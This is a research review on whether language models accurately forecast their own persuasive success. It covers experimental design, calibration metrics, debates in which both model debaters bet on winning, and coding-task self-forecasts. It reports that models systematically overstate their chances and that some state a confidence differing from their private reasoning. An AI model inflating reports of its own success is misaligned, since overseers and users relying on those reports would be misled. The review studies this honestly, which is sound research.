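# Do language models accurately predict their own persuasive success on particular audiences?

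## What a forecast of persuasive success is and how it can be checked

Large language models can sometimes change people's minds by arguing for a position in conversation. A model can also estimate beforehand how far it will succeed. It might forecast that a ten-minute conversation will raise support for a policy by 12 points on a 100-point scale, or that a particular opponent has a 30% chance of changing their mind. Such an estimate is a self-forecast if the model makes it before anyone knows the outcome. The question is whether self-forecasts match the change that researchers then measure in people, and whether they still match when the listeners oppose the claim, know the subject well or distrust the persuader.

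Language models could plausibly be good or bad at forecasting their own persuasive success. Their training text includes a good deal of research on what persuades people, and a model can partly predict the arguments it will use. But a model forecasting whether it will persuade someone has to estimate the listener as well as its own ability, whereas forecasting whether it will solve an algebra problem requires estimating only its ability. Persuaders also rarely learn how well they did, since a listener who replies "good point" and leaves may have moved 20 points or none. Finally, a model instructed to argue for a claim may be biased toward forecasting success.

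### How an experiment measures persuasion

Checking a forecast of persuasion requires a measured result, which usually comes from a randomised experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the mean opinion after the conversation among people whom a model tried to persuade, minus the mean opinion in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same design. Each listener rates their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns the listener to either a text conversation with a persuader or a chat with a chatbot about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards, the listener rates the same stance again.

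Suppose both groups start at an average rating of 45. The listeners who talked to the persuader finish at 57, and the control group finishes at 47. The persuasive effect is 10 points, not 12, because the control group shows that ratings would have risen by 2 points anyway. Ratings can change without the persuader because people have second thoughts or read the question differently the second time.

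We can't directly observe the effect of a persuasive conversation on an individual listener. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Each listener u has two potential ratings, Yₜ(u) after the persuasive conversation and Y_c(u) after the control chat. The effect on that listener is Yₜ(u) − Y_c(u), but the listener has only one of the two conversations, so we can observe only one rating. We can instead estimate the average effect over a population, which equals the average of Yₜ minus the average of Y_c, by using some listeners for the first average and others for the second. Random assignment justifies using different listeners. If listeners chose for themselves, the open-minded might pick the persuasive conversation, and the two groups would differ from the start.

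This limits which forecasts anyone can check. An experiment can test "My arguments will move people like Anna by 15 points on average", given enough people like Anna, but no experiment can confirm "My arguments will move Anna by 15 points", because that is a claim about a single causal effect. Doctors face the same difficulty when they want to know how much a drug will help one patient. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2022) treats an "individualized" effect as the expected difference between treatment and no treatment for people with a given set of recorded characteristics. Adding characteristics narrows the group, but the effect is still an average over a group. One method the paper examines pairs each treated patient with an untreated patient whose predicted effect is similar, and uses the difference between their outcomes as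 an estimate of the effect that can't be observed. This works well only if the two patients are alike in the characteristics that matter, since otherwise the difference also reflects how ill each would have been without the drug.

Researchers can check a weaker forecast about one person, which is the change between the first rating and the second. If Anna goes from 30 to 45, a forecast of 15 was right. But attributing those 15 points to the persuader requires assuming that her rating would otherwise have stayed at 30, and that answering the question the first time did not affect her second answer. Holland calls assumptions of this type temporal stability and causal transience. They are reasonable for a light switch but much less so for opinions, and they are especially risky for opponents. People who give a very low rating once tend to give a slightly higher one the next time, because part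 of any extreme answer is chance. A group picked for its low ratings will therefore drift upwards without any persuasion, and a forecaster who expected opponents' ratings to rise would look better at predicting persuasion than it is. Comparing the group with a control group of opponents removes the problem, because the control group drifts too.

A forecast must also specify the outcome it predicts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that researchers measured attitudes, intentions and actual behaviour, using scales with 5, 7 or 101 points or a plain yes or no. Some studies only asked people how effective a message seemed. A forecast such as "I will be fairly persuasive" could be right on one of these measures and wrong on another. The comparison also matters, because an effect measured against a neutral chat will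 generally be larger than one measured against a good leaflet on the same subject. The date of the second rating matters too if opinions slip back over the following weeks.

### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

The simplest forecasts to score are probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a listener who opposed a policy supports it after the conversation. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that about 70% of attempts succeed when it gives them a 70% chance. It is overconfident if its probabilities are on average higher than the share of attempts that succeed. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, and it does not require much insight. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70%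 of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher forecasts to the attempts, messages or listeners that turn out better. The usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains as a bet. For persuasion, the bet is that a randomly drawn listener who was persuaded had a higher forecast than a randomly drawn listener who was not. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so adding ten percentage points to every forecast would change a model's calibration but not its AUROC.

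The Brier score takes account of both properties. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasts. In the form now usual for yes-or-no outcomes it is

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to attempt i, and yᵢ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version counted the "yes" and the "no" separately, so its values are twice as large.)

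If a model tries to persuade ten opponents and three change their minds, a forecaster that gives each of them a 30% chance gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecaster that is certain of success every time scores 0.70. A third forecaster, which gives 80% to the three who change their minds and 40% to the seven who don't, scores about 0.12. This third forecaster is overconfident, because its forecasts average 52% and only 30% of the attempts succeed, but it still scores best because it discriminates between the people who are persuaded and those who aren't. A study that reports only a Brier score therefore can't show whether a forecaster is overconfident.

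Exaggerating a forecast also makes the expected score worse. Brier remarked that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". If the true chance of success is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

The same ideas apply, with small changes, when the forecast is a number of points rather than a probability. Calibration then means that when a model forecasts an effect of about 10 points, the measured effects average about 10. In an invented example, two models each forecast the persuasive effect on two audiences of equal size. The actual effect is 10 points in the first audience and 4 in the second.

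| | Measured effect | Model A's forecast | Model B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audience | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Second audience | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| Average | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| Average error | | +5 | +6 |
| Gap between audiences | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Both models are overconfident, Model A by an average of 5 points and Model B by 6. Model A is therefore the better forecaster by average error, and squaring the errors before averaging them gives the same ranking (34 against 36). But Model A forecasts the same change for both audiences, so its forecasts don't help predict which audience will move further. Model B gets the difference between the audiences exactly right, so anyone who knew its bias could subtract 6 points and get both forecasts right. Subtracting 5 from Model A's forecasts leaves 7 for both audiences, which is 3 points too low for one and 3 too high for the other.

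That corrected Model A would have an average error of zero. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who maintain a guide to checking forecasts, warns that a bad forecast can get a perfect score on this measure because errors in opposite directions cancel. It also warns that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance and bias the result towards the most common kind of case. If nine listeners in ten are mildly sympathetic and the rest are hostile, a model can look well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about the hostile listeners.

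Model B's fault is easier to repair than Model A's, but the 6-point correction has to come from earlier results, and it helps only if the bias is about the same for the next audience. A model that overestimates its persuasive success by 2 points with friendly audiences and by 15 with hostile ones needs a separate correction for each, and finding those corrections requires experiments with both kinds of audience.

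### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

A good self-forecast for a particular audience draws on at least three abilities, and a model may have one without the others.

One kind of forecast estimates how much a message will persuade people on average, whoever wrote it. The forecaster reads the text, or a description of a conversation, and doesn't need to be a persuader itself.

Forecasting its own effect is different for a model because the conversation has not happened yet, so it has to anticipate what it will say and how well it will respond to objections. It may have an advantage if it knows things about its own habits that an outsider doesn't, or a handicap if it rates its own arguments too highly. A model that is excellent at judging other people's leaflets could therefore still be poor at predicting its own persuasive success.

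A model can also forecast how the effect varies with the audience. This requires identifying which characteristics of listeners, called moderators, go with larger or smaller effects. Prior attitude and knowledge of the subject are two candidates. A model might predict its average effect to within a point and still fail to predict that one group moves twice as far as another, as Model A would have done had it forecast 7 for both groups.

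Few studies directly test a model's own forecast of how well its own message will persuade human listeners. Most meet only one or two of these three conditions. Many experiments use simulated listeners, which are language models or other programs that play the part of the person being persuaded. A model that accurately forecasts how simulated listeners will respond may not do so for people.

### An experiment that would test all three

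The parts of a full test already exist in separate fields. Researchers would ask the model for its forecasts before any of the conversations began. They would tell it the claim, the format of the conversation, the control condition, the rating scale and the audience, and they would store its answers so that nobody could revise them. They should also fix the wording of the request in advance because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model's stated confidence is sensitive to how the prompt is phrased. If the model will know during the conversation that its listener is an opponent, the forecast request should say so.

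Before the conversation, human listeners would then rate the claim and answer questions about their knowledge and their trust in AI, since a persuasive conversation could change their answers. The researchers would use these answers to place each listener in an audience group defined beforehand. Within each group, they would randomly assign listeners to talk with the persuader or have a neutral chat. This would give one persuasive effect per group to compare with the forecast for that group. For listeners who began as opponents, the researchers could also record whether each ended up in favour, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the 2026 experiments. That outcome suits the Brier score, but it is again a before-and-after change and must be compared with the control group.

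Defining the groups in advance guards against mistaking chance differences for real ones. The 2026 experiments divided listeners in 14 prespecified ways. If none of 14 such divisions mattered and each had a 5% chance of appearing to matter, the chance that at least one would appear to matter is about 51%, assuming the tests are independent. A researcher who could choose the groups afterwards could usually find one that made the forecaster look better or worse than it was.

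The forecasts should also be compared with a simple reference. Meteorologists use references such as the long-run average for the time of year, and the natural equivalent here is a forecast of the same average effect for every group. In the two-audience example, a forecast of 7 for both has a mean squared error of 9, far lower than either model's. A more demanding reference would account for the limits of the scale. A listener who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who already agree have less room to move. A model could therefore forecast smaller effects on supporters using only the fact that the scale stops at 100.

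To show that a model knows something about itself in particular, researchers also need a second model to forecast the first one's success from the same information. Research on whether models can report on their own workings already uses this kind of comparison. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with privileged access to its own state should judge that state better than another model that sees the same prompt and text. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measures a model's self-descriptions against an outside view rather than against chance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ask both a model and an outside predictor whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour.

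A persuader may forecast its own success better than a very different model does because it is the better forecaster in general, or because it resembles itself more than the other model does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the objection that models may simply be better at predicting models that resemble them. It would be safer to have several models each forecast their own persuasive effects and one another's. How well a model forecasts the others' effects indicates its general skill, and a model that still does unusually well on its own conversations after allowing for that skill is a better candidate for self-knowledge. It would also be worth asking a fresh copy of the persuader, with no instruction to argue for anything, to make the same forecast for an unnamed AI system. If the copy gives lower numbers, either the role of advocate or the knowledge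 that the forecast is about itself is raising the persuader's forecast.

The main practical obstacle is the number of listeners needed. Suppose ratings after the conversation have a standard deviation of 30 points, and each audience has 200 listeners with the persuader and 200 in the control group. The difference between two audiences' effects then has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way, too wide to detect the 6-point gap in the example. Adjusting for each listener's first rating shrinks the margin to about 5 points if first and second ratings correlate at 0.8. But this still takes 800 listeners to compare one pair of audiences, and a model that guesses which of the two will move further is right half the time. A convincing test of discrimination would need perhaps ten or more audiences, over several issues, and so several thousand people.

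## Debaters that forecast their own victory

Searches on 6 December 2026 found no published study in which a language model forecast its own persuasive effect on human listeners. Two recent experiments measured a model's persuasive effect on people, but neither appears to have asked the model to predict it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), GPT-5 argued with people in conversations of up to ten messages a side, and the listeners reported their support for a proposition beforehand and after each message they received. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 played a persuasion game with human listeners. It succeeded in 58% of games when the researchers told the listeners what to value, and in 66% when the listeners followed their own preferences. Calibrated forecasts from o3 would have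 averaged about 58% and 66% in those two conditions.

The closest substitute is a debate between two models that each forecast their own victory, as in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025). The models wrote their own speeches, but no human audience heard them. The experiment therefore tests whether a model judges its own arguments realistically against an opponent's, but not whether it can predict how a person will react.

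### The debates and the bets

Prasad and Nguyen used ten models available in early 2025 and six policy motions. In each version of the experiment, they ran 60 three-round debates, with one debater assigned to support the motion and the other to oppose it. After each speech, the debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. Prasad and Nguyen read a bet of 70 as a 70% chance of winning.

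When different models debated each other, their opening bets on their own victory averaged 72.9% and their final bets averaged 83.3%. We can tell that these averages are too high without knowing the results, because every debate has two debaters and only one winner. In most other settings we would need the results, since a group of excellent persuaders might really succeed 83% of the time.

### Why the two forecasts should sum to 100

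Suppose debater A has a true chance of p% of winning. If draws are impossible, debater B's chance is 100 − p. A forecasts a, and B forecasts b. A's forecast is too high by a − p, and B's is too high by b − (100 − p). When we add the two errors, p cancels out:

(a − p) + (b − (100 − p)) = a + b − 100

We can therefore calculate the combined error without knowing which debater was better or which one won. If A forecasts an 80% chance of winning and B forecasts 75%, their forecasts add up to 155%, which is 55 points too high.

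We can't tell from this how to divide the 55 points between them. If A was certain to win, A was underconfident by 20 points and B was overconfident by 75. Such mismatches happen. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that o3 clearly beat the other models in a round-robin tournament judged by language models. A bet of 80 from o3 against a weak opponent might be about right, but then the opponent should have bet about 20.

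The argument is stronger over a whole set of debates because exactly half of the debaters win, whoever the judge is, so calibrated forecasts must average 50%. The opening bets averaged 22.9 points too high and the final bets 33.3. If every debater had always stated 83.3%, the average final bet, their average Brier score would have been 0.36, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

In 61.7% of the debates, both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of victory. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong for a single debate. Two debaters who have each just written an unusually good speech might both reasonably expect to win before either sees the other's.

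But if the debaters were calibrated, both sides could forecast 75% or more in at most a third of debates. Let f be the share of debates in which both do. Each of these debates has one confident winner and one confident loser, so only half of their confident forecasts come true. To bring the success rate of all confident forecasts up to 75%, the remaining debates would have to supply at least 2f more confident winners, each facing an opponent who was not confident. Each remaining debate can supply only one, so f + 2f can't exceed 1, and f can't exceed a third. The observed share was 61.7%, nearly twice that limit. With only 60 debates, chance could push the share somewhat above a third, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

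### Confidence that rose on both sides

The increase during the debates is a separate sign of bias. A strong rebuttal should raise one debater's forecast and lower the other's by the same amount, for example from 50% each to 70% and 30%. As a debate goes on, calibrated forecasts should spread apart while their average stays at 50%. Prasad and Nguyen instead found that the average rose by 10.4 points between the first bet and the last. The debaters might have given more weight to their own good points than to their opponents', or become more committed to the side they were arguing.

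The models may have bet high because each rated itself stronger than its opponents. To test this, Prasad and Nguyen also made each model debate a copy of itself. In another version, they told the model that its chance of winning was exactly 50%.

| Debate | Average opening bet | Average final bet | Final excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 33.3 points |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 25.2 points |
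| Two copies, told the odds are 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 points |

When a model debated a copy of itself, it couldn't be the better debater, although it might have been given the easier side of the motion. Its bets on winning still started well above 50% and rose by about as much as they did against other models, so superior ability can't justify the overconfidence.

Models that were told their odds of winning were 50% adopted that figure for their opening bets, and their final bets were far less excessive than in the ordinary debates between copies. But their average bet still rose by 7 points over the three rounds, even though the true average could not change. In a rerun with four rounds, opening bets averaged 49.7%.

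The bias varied considerably with the set-up, which makes it hard to correct. Subtracting 23 points from the opening bets would fix their average in debates between different models, but would make the forecasts of the debaters who knew the odds far too low. Telling a model its odds looks like a better remedy, but someone has to measure them first. For example, a researcher could tell o3 about its 66% success rate in the persuasion games before another round of the same game.

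People also overestimate their chances in debates. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which human debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, which is 15 points too high if they won half their debates. The models' opening bets were higher than the human average against other models, but about the same against their own copies. The 2007 study also involved a different competition and different conditions, so the comparison is weak evidence that models are more overconfident than people.

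### What a bet says about a belief

The bets might not be equal to the models' real estimates of their chances. According to the rules in an appendix to Prasad and Nguyen's paper, the winner takes both stakes. Suppose a debater stakes b, its opponent stakes c, and the debater's chance of winning, as a fraction, is p. Its expected gain is

p × c − (1 − p) × b

The debater can't influence c, because the bets are private. Raising b doesn't increase what the debater collects if it wins, but does increase what it loses if it doesn't. A debater that cared only about its winnings should therefore bet zero, however strong its case. Under the Brier score, by contrast, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief.

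The models evidently didn't follow this reasoning, or their bets would have been close to zero. They probably treated the bet as a statement of confidence, as Prasad and Nguyen intended. But they might also have treated it as an ordinary even-money bet, where a gambler who wants the highest expected return stakes everything as soon as the odds are slightly favourable, so a bet of 80 could express a belief of only 55%. Prasad and Nguyen also found that the models' private reasoning sometimes implied a different confidence from the one they stated. The direction of the bias is therefore more certain than its size, and repeating the experiment with a plain question about probability would be useful.

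The models had also been assigned a side and were trying to win, so they might have expressed confidence because advocates do, which could explain why their bets averaged above 50%. Which side they are assigned also affects how well they argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* asked models which position they preferred on subjective questions and found that they argued more persuasively for the positions they already held. A debater assigned a position it doesn't hold should therefore bet less, but its opponent should bet more, so this effect can't explain the high average.

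In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two reasoning models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, answer questions about cause and effect and debate when they disagreed, without assigning them sides. Either model could accept the other's criticism and change its answer. When a model defended its answer instead, its confidence did not fall. This suggests that criticism may fail to reduce a model's confidence even when nobody has assigned it a side. However, the prompt encouraged the model that spoke first to be more self-confident, and both models rated whether their answers were correct, not whether they would persuade anyone. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that models also overestimate their success on tasks without an opponent, so some of the bias may have little to do with debating.

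### Whether the confident debaters won

We can't tell from any of these averages whether the models could distinguish the debates they would win from those they would lose. To find out, we would need to compare the bets with verdicts.

Prasad and Nguyen had a jury of language models judge the 60 debates, but they report no comparison between the jury's verdicts and the bets. The verdicts would also have been a poor standard, because the jurors were unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates and chose the side opposing the motion in 71.7%. The six motions might have been easier to oppose, or the jurors might have favoured opposition speeches for some other reason.

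In either case, a forecaster could have done fairly well without reading any of the speeches. Giving every opponent a 72% chance and every supporter 28% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.20 against this jury, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. A debater that bet more when opposing the motion might therefore seem to be assessing its own arguments when it was only betting on the side that usually wins. A good test would have to compare debaters on the same side.

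Research on debates about factual questions offers only indirect evidence. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), models' confidence after the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence after the first, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that models' confidence in right and wrong answers differed less after debate than after each model revised its answer alone.

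Models might not learn much from losing either. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), models learned whether they had won a debate and were then asked to explain the result. Winners tended to credit their own performance, while losers more often blamed competitive tactics. If a model used explanations like these when making its next forecast, a defeat would lower its confidence too little. But the models were explaining a result they already knew, not making a forecast.

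### From beating an opponent to persuading a person

A forecast of victory compares a debater with its opponent, whereas a persuasive effect compares listeners who heard the persuader with a control group. A debater can persuade listeners and still lose, and a judge can name a winner in a debate that changed nobody's mind. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite human debaters raised listeners' agreement by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. A debater in the humans' position could correctly predict a substantial effect but wrongly predict victory.

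The argument that forecasts must sum to 100 also doesn't apply when a model talks to a listener without an opponent. A model could in principle persuade 90% of its listeners or none of them, so its forecast has to be compared with what the listeners do. Language models aren't a safe substitute for those listeners. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), 25 AI researchers and several language models judged persuasive messages written in different ways. The researchers gave more weight to emotional resonance, while the models tended to prefer messages with a structured logic. A model that had learned to forecast the verdicts of AI judges could therefore overestimate how well a carefully reasoned message would persuade a person.

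Human judges also disagree with each other. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) asked people to choose the more persuasive of two debaters and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.188, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Yet the overall ranking of the 22 debaters was stable, because individual differences average out over many judgements. A debater would therefore be more likely to forecast its success correctly with an audience than with one unknown judge.

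*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of debates in which researchers could test such a forecast. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, debated 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates, each rated by five people. The model won 51.2% of the time. If it had made the same average opening bet as Prasad and Nguyen's models, it would have overestimated its win rate by about 22 percentage points. Raters' own opinions also tended to move towards the side they thought had won, which suggests that winning and persuading are related. But the direction of the effect is unclear, since raters may name a side the winner because their opinions have moved towards it.

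The searches found no replication of Prasad and Nguyen's experiment with models from 2026. Models have changed so much since early 2025 that the bias could now be much larger or smaller. A replication would be cheap, because measuring average overconfidence in a debate requires neither judges nor listeners. It could also begin to test forecasts for particular audiences. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* gave its debaters a description of a judge whose views conflicted with their own. If researchers gave both debaters such a description and asked for their forecasts, the debater arguing against the judge's views should lower its forecast and its opponent should raise its own by the same amount. If both forecasts stayed high, the debaters would not be taking the audience into account.

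## Models that forecast their own success on tasks

The debates can't show whether a model gives higher forecasts to the attempts that succeed, because nobody compared the debaters' bets with the verdicts. Coding tasks can show this, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. The experiments below show how well models forecast their own success on tasks where they don't have to persuade anyone.

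The most detailed study, by Barkan and colleagues, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It covers Llama, GPT and Claude models.

### Forecasts made before writing any code

The simplest experiment used BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 short Python problems. Barkan and colleagues showed a model each problem, told it not to solve the problem yet, and asked for the percentage chance that it would succeed in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. The model then wrote the program separately. The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that newer models can produce before answering, because a model could have used it to solve the problem and then judged the finished answer.

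Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing problems they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were generally no better at making this distinction, though the Claude family was a partial exception. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the ability to distinguish the two kinds of problems seemed to improve too. Most Claude models were still worse at distinguishing them than several Llama and GPT models. The newest Claude model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

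Later studies indicate how large the overconfidence can be. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) collected forecasts on two sets of tasks in which a model configures or repairs a computer system by typing commands. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second copy of the model forecast the success of 100 repairs to large software projects. This copy could read the project but not change or run anything. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra forecast whether it would settle open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics.

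| Model | Tasks | Actual success | Average forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal tasks, easier set | 73% | 13 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal tasks, harder set | 62% | 15 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal tasks, easier set | 42% | 38 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal tasks, harder set | 22% | 41 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 22% | 77 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 10% | 51 points |

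The errors tend to be largest on tasks where models rarely succeed. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 10 percentage points. But Suvarna and colleagues also found that when models moved to the harder set of tasks, their success rates fell more than their forecasts did. If models do the same when forecasting persuasion, their forecasts will be most inflated for the listeners who are hardest to persuade.

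The result for the conjectures probably exaggerates the bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose the problems itself and kept only those it gave at least a 50% chance of success. Selecting problems this way will include more that the model overestimated than underestimated, even if its errors would cancel out over all the problems it considered. The same problem would arise if a model chose which people to try to persuade.

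The model's ranking of the conjectures was much better than its percentages. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, against 0.5 for guessing, but with only nine successes the margin of error is roughly 0.2 either way. The advance forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected separated successes from failures less well, with AUROCs of 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2 Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

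### When an inflated forecast leads to a bad decision

Overconfidence matters most when failure is costly. Suppose success brings a gain g, failure brings a loss c, and declining brings nothing. If the chance of success is p, the expected result of an attempt is

p × g − (1 − p) × c

An attempt is worth making only when the probability of success, p, is greater than c/(g + c), where g is the gain from success and c is the loss from failure. When the gain and the loss are equal, this threshold is 50%. For a contract that pays $1 for a working program and charges $3 for a faulty one, it is 3/(1 + 3), or 75%.

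Now suppose a model's forecasts for such contracts are always 20 points too high:

| True chance | Forecast | Decision based on the forecast | True expected result of attempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | Decline | −$1.00 |
| 60% | 80% | Attempt | −$0.60 |
| 80% | 100% | Attempt | +$0.20 |

In the middle row, the model's forecast implies an average gain of 20 cents (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3), but the model loses 60 cents on average. An accurate forecast would have led it to decline. In the other two rows its overconfidence does no harm, because the forecast and the true chance are on the same side of the threshold. The same rule applies to persuasion. If a fundraiser gains $100 from each donor they win over and loses $300 in future gifts from each donor they annoy, they should approach only donors with a better than 75% chance of agreeing.

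Barkan and colleagues tested decisions like these by offering models a series of nine programming contracts, and repeated this 512 times. A model gained $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. On average, the model could solve the problems in half of the contracts, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing. A model that forecast perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether its program had passed, and the record of earlier contracts stayed in the conversation. The instructions told it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

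Experience helped some models much more than others. GPT 4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and its profit stayed at about zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. But its forecasts of success had fallen only somewhat, and it had not become better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

Sonnet 3.5 could earn more without discriminating better because it had started to use its existing ability to tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. If 50 of 100 contracts are solvable, a model that accepts them all earns $50, loses $50 and ends with nothing. If it instead accepts only the 50 with the highest forecasts, and 30 of those are solvable, it earns $30, loses $20 and ends with $10. Sonnet 3.5 in effect accepted only contracts with forecasts well above 50%. Barkan and colleagues call this risk aversion, and it partly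 offset the inflated forecasts.

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also became much more profitable, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model fully corrected its forecasts, which still averaged more than 50% on the ninth contract. Full correction was perhaps too much to expect, because the models had only eight earlier contracts to go on and got no feedback on those they declined. But the feedback they did get was immediate and unambiguous, unlike the feedback persuaders normally get.

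Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided roughly rationally, given their forecasts. At each level of accumulated profit, a single cut-off in the forecast accounted for nearly all of a model's decisions to accept or decline. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model wrote its forecast and then its decision in the same reply. A model that has just written "90%" will probably accept to stay consistent, even if that number doesn't reflect what would otherwise have guided its decision.

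### Forecasts during a long task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' forecasts improve partway through a task, which matters because a persuader could revise its forecast during a conversation. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software faults to repair, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and asked for a new forecast after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned before acting forecast no more accurately than the rest.

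The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, but then became worse at it than they had been at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on the faults they would eventually repair, which set those tasks apart. Then it also rose, slowly, on the tasks they would fail.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell instead when a second copy of the model monitored the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was too low, since 27% of the repairs succeeded. The decline was little help in spotting failures, because forecasts fell slightly further on the repairs that succeeded than on those that failed. The opposite trends could be due to the newer models, the harder tasks or the separate monitor, which the researchers told to look for signs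 of confusion.

When Kaddour and colleagues showed a second copy of the model a completed repair, its forecasts distinguished successes from failures slightly less well than forecasts made before the work began, though the difference could be due to chance. They suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the model from how difficult the task was. Asking the model to search for bugs before forecasting reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, this lowered the forecasts for good and bad repairs about equally, so the model was no better at telling them apart.

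Similarly, a model could become more confident that it will persuade someone because its argument is fluent. Asking the model to list a listener's likely objections before forecasting would be an easy remedy to try, but researchers would need to check whether it helps the model distinguish listeners it will persuade from those it won't, or only lowers every forecast.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

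Some tasks are hard for everyone, so a model could forecast its success quite well without knowing anything particular about itself. The contract experiment can't separate self-knowledge from a general sense of difficulty. Barkan and colleagues built it from problems that their original models had either all solved or all failed, so a general sense of difficulty was enough to choose well.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The researchers asked models to predict a property of their own answer to a hypothetical prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then gave each model the actual prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction.

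Without special training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same examples. Both then predicted the first model's behaviour on kinds of prompt that were not in this training. If the examples were the only source of knowledge about the first model, the two should have done about equally well.

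| Model to be predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% correct | 36.6% correct (Llama 70B) |

The advantage appears in both rows, which matters because if GPT-4o were simply the better predictor, it would also have predicted Llama better than Llama did. More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving at about 35% correct. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one point.

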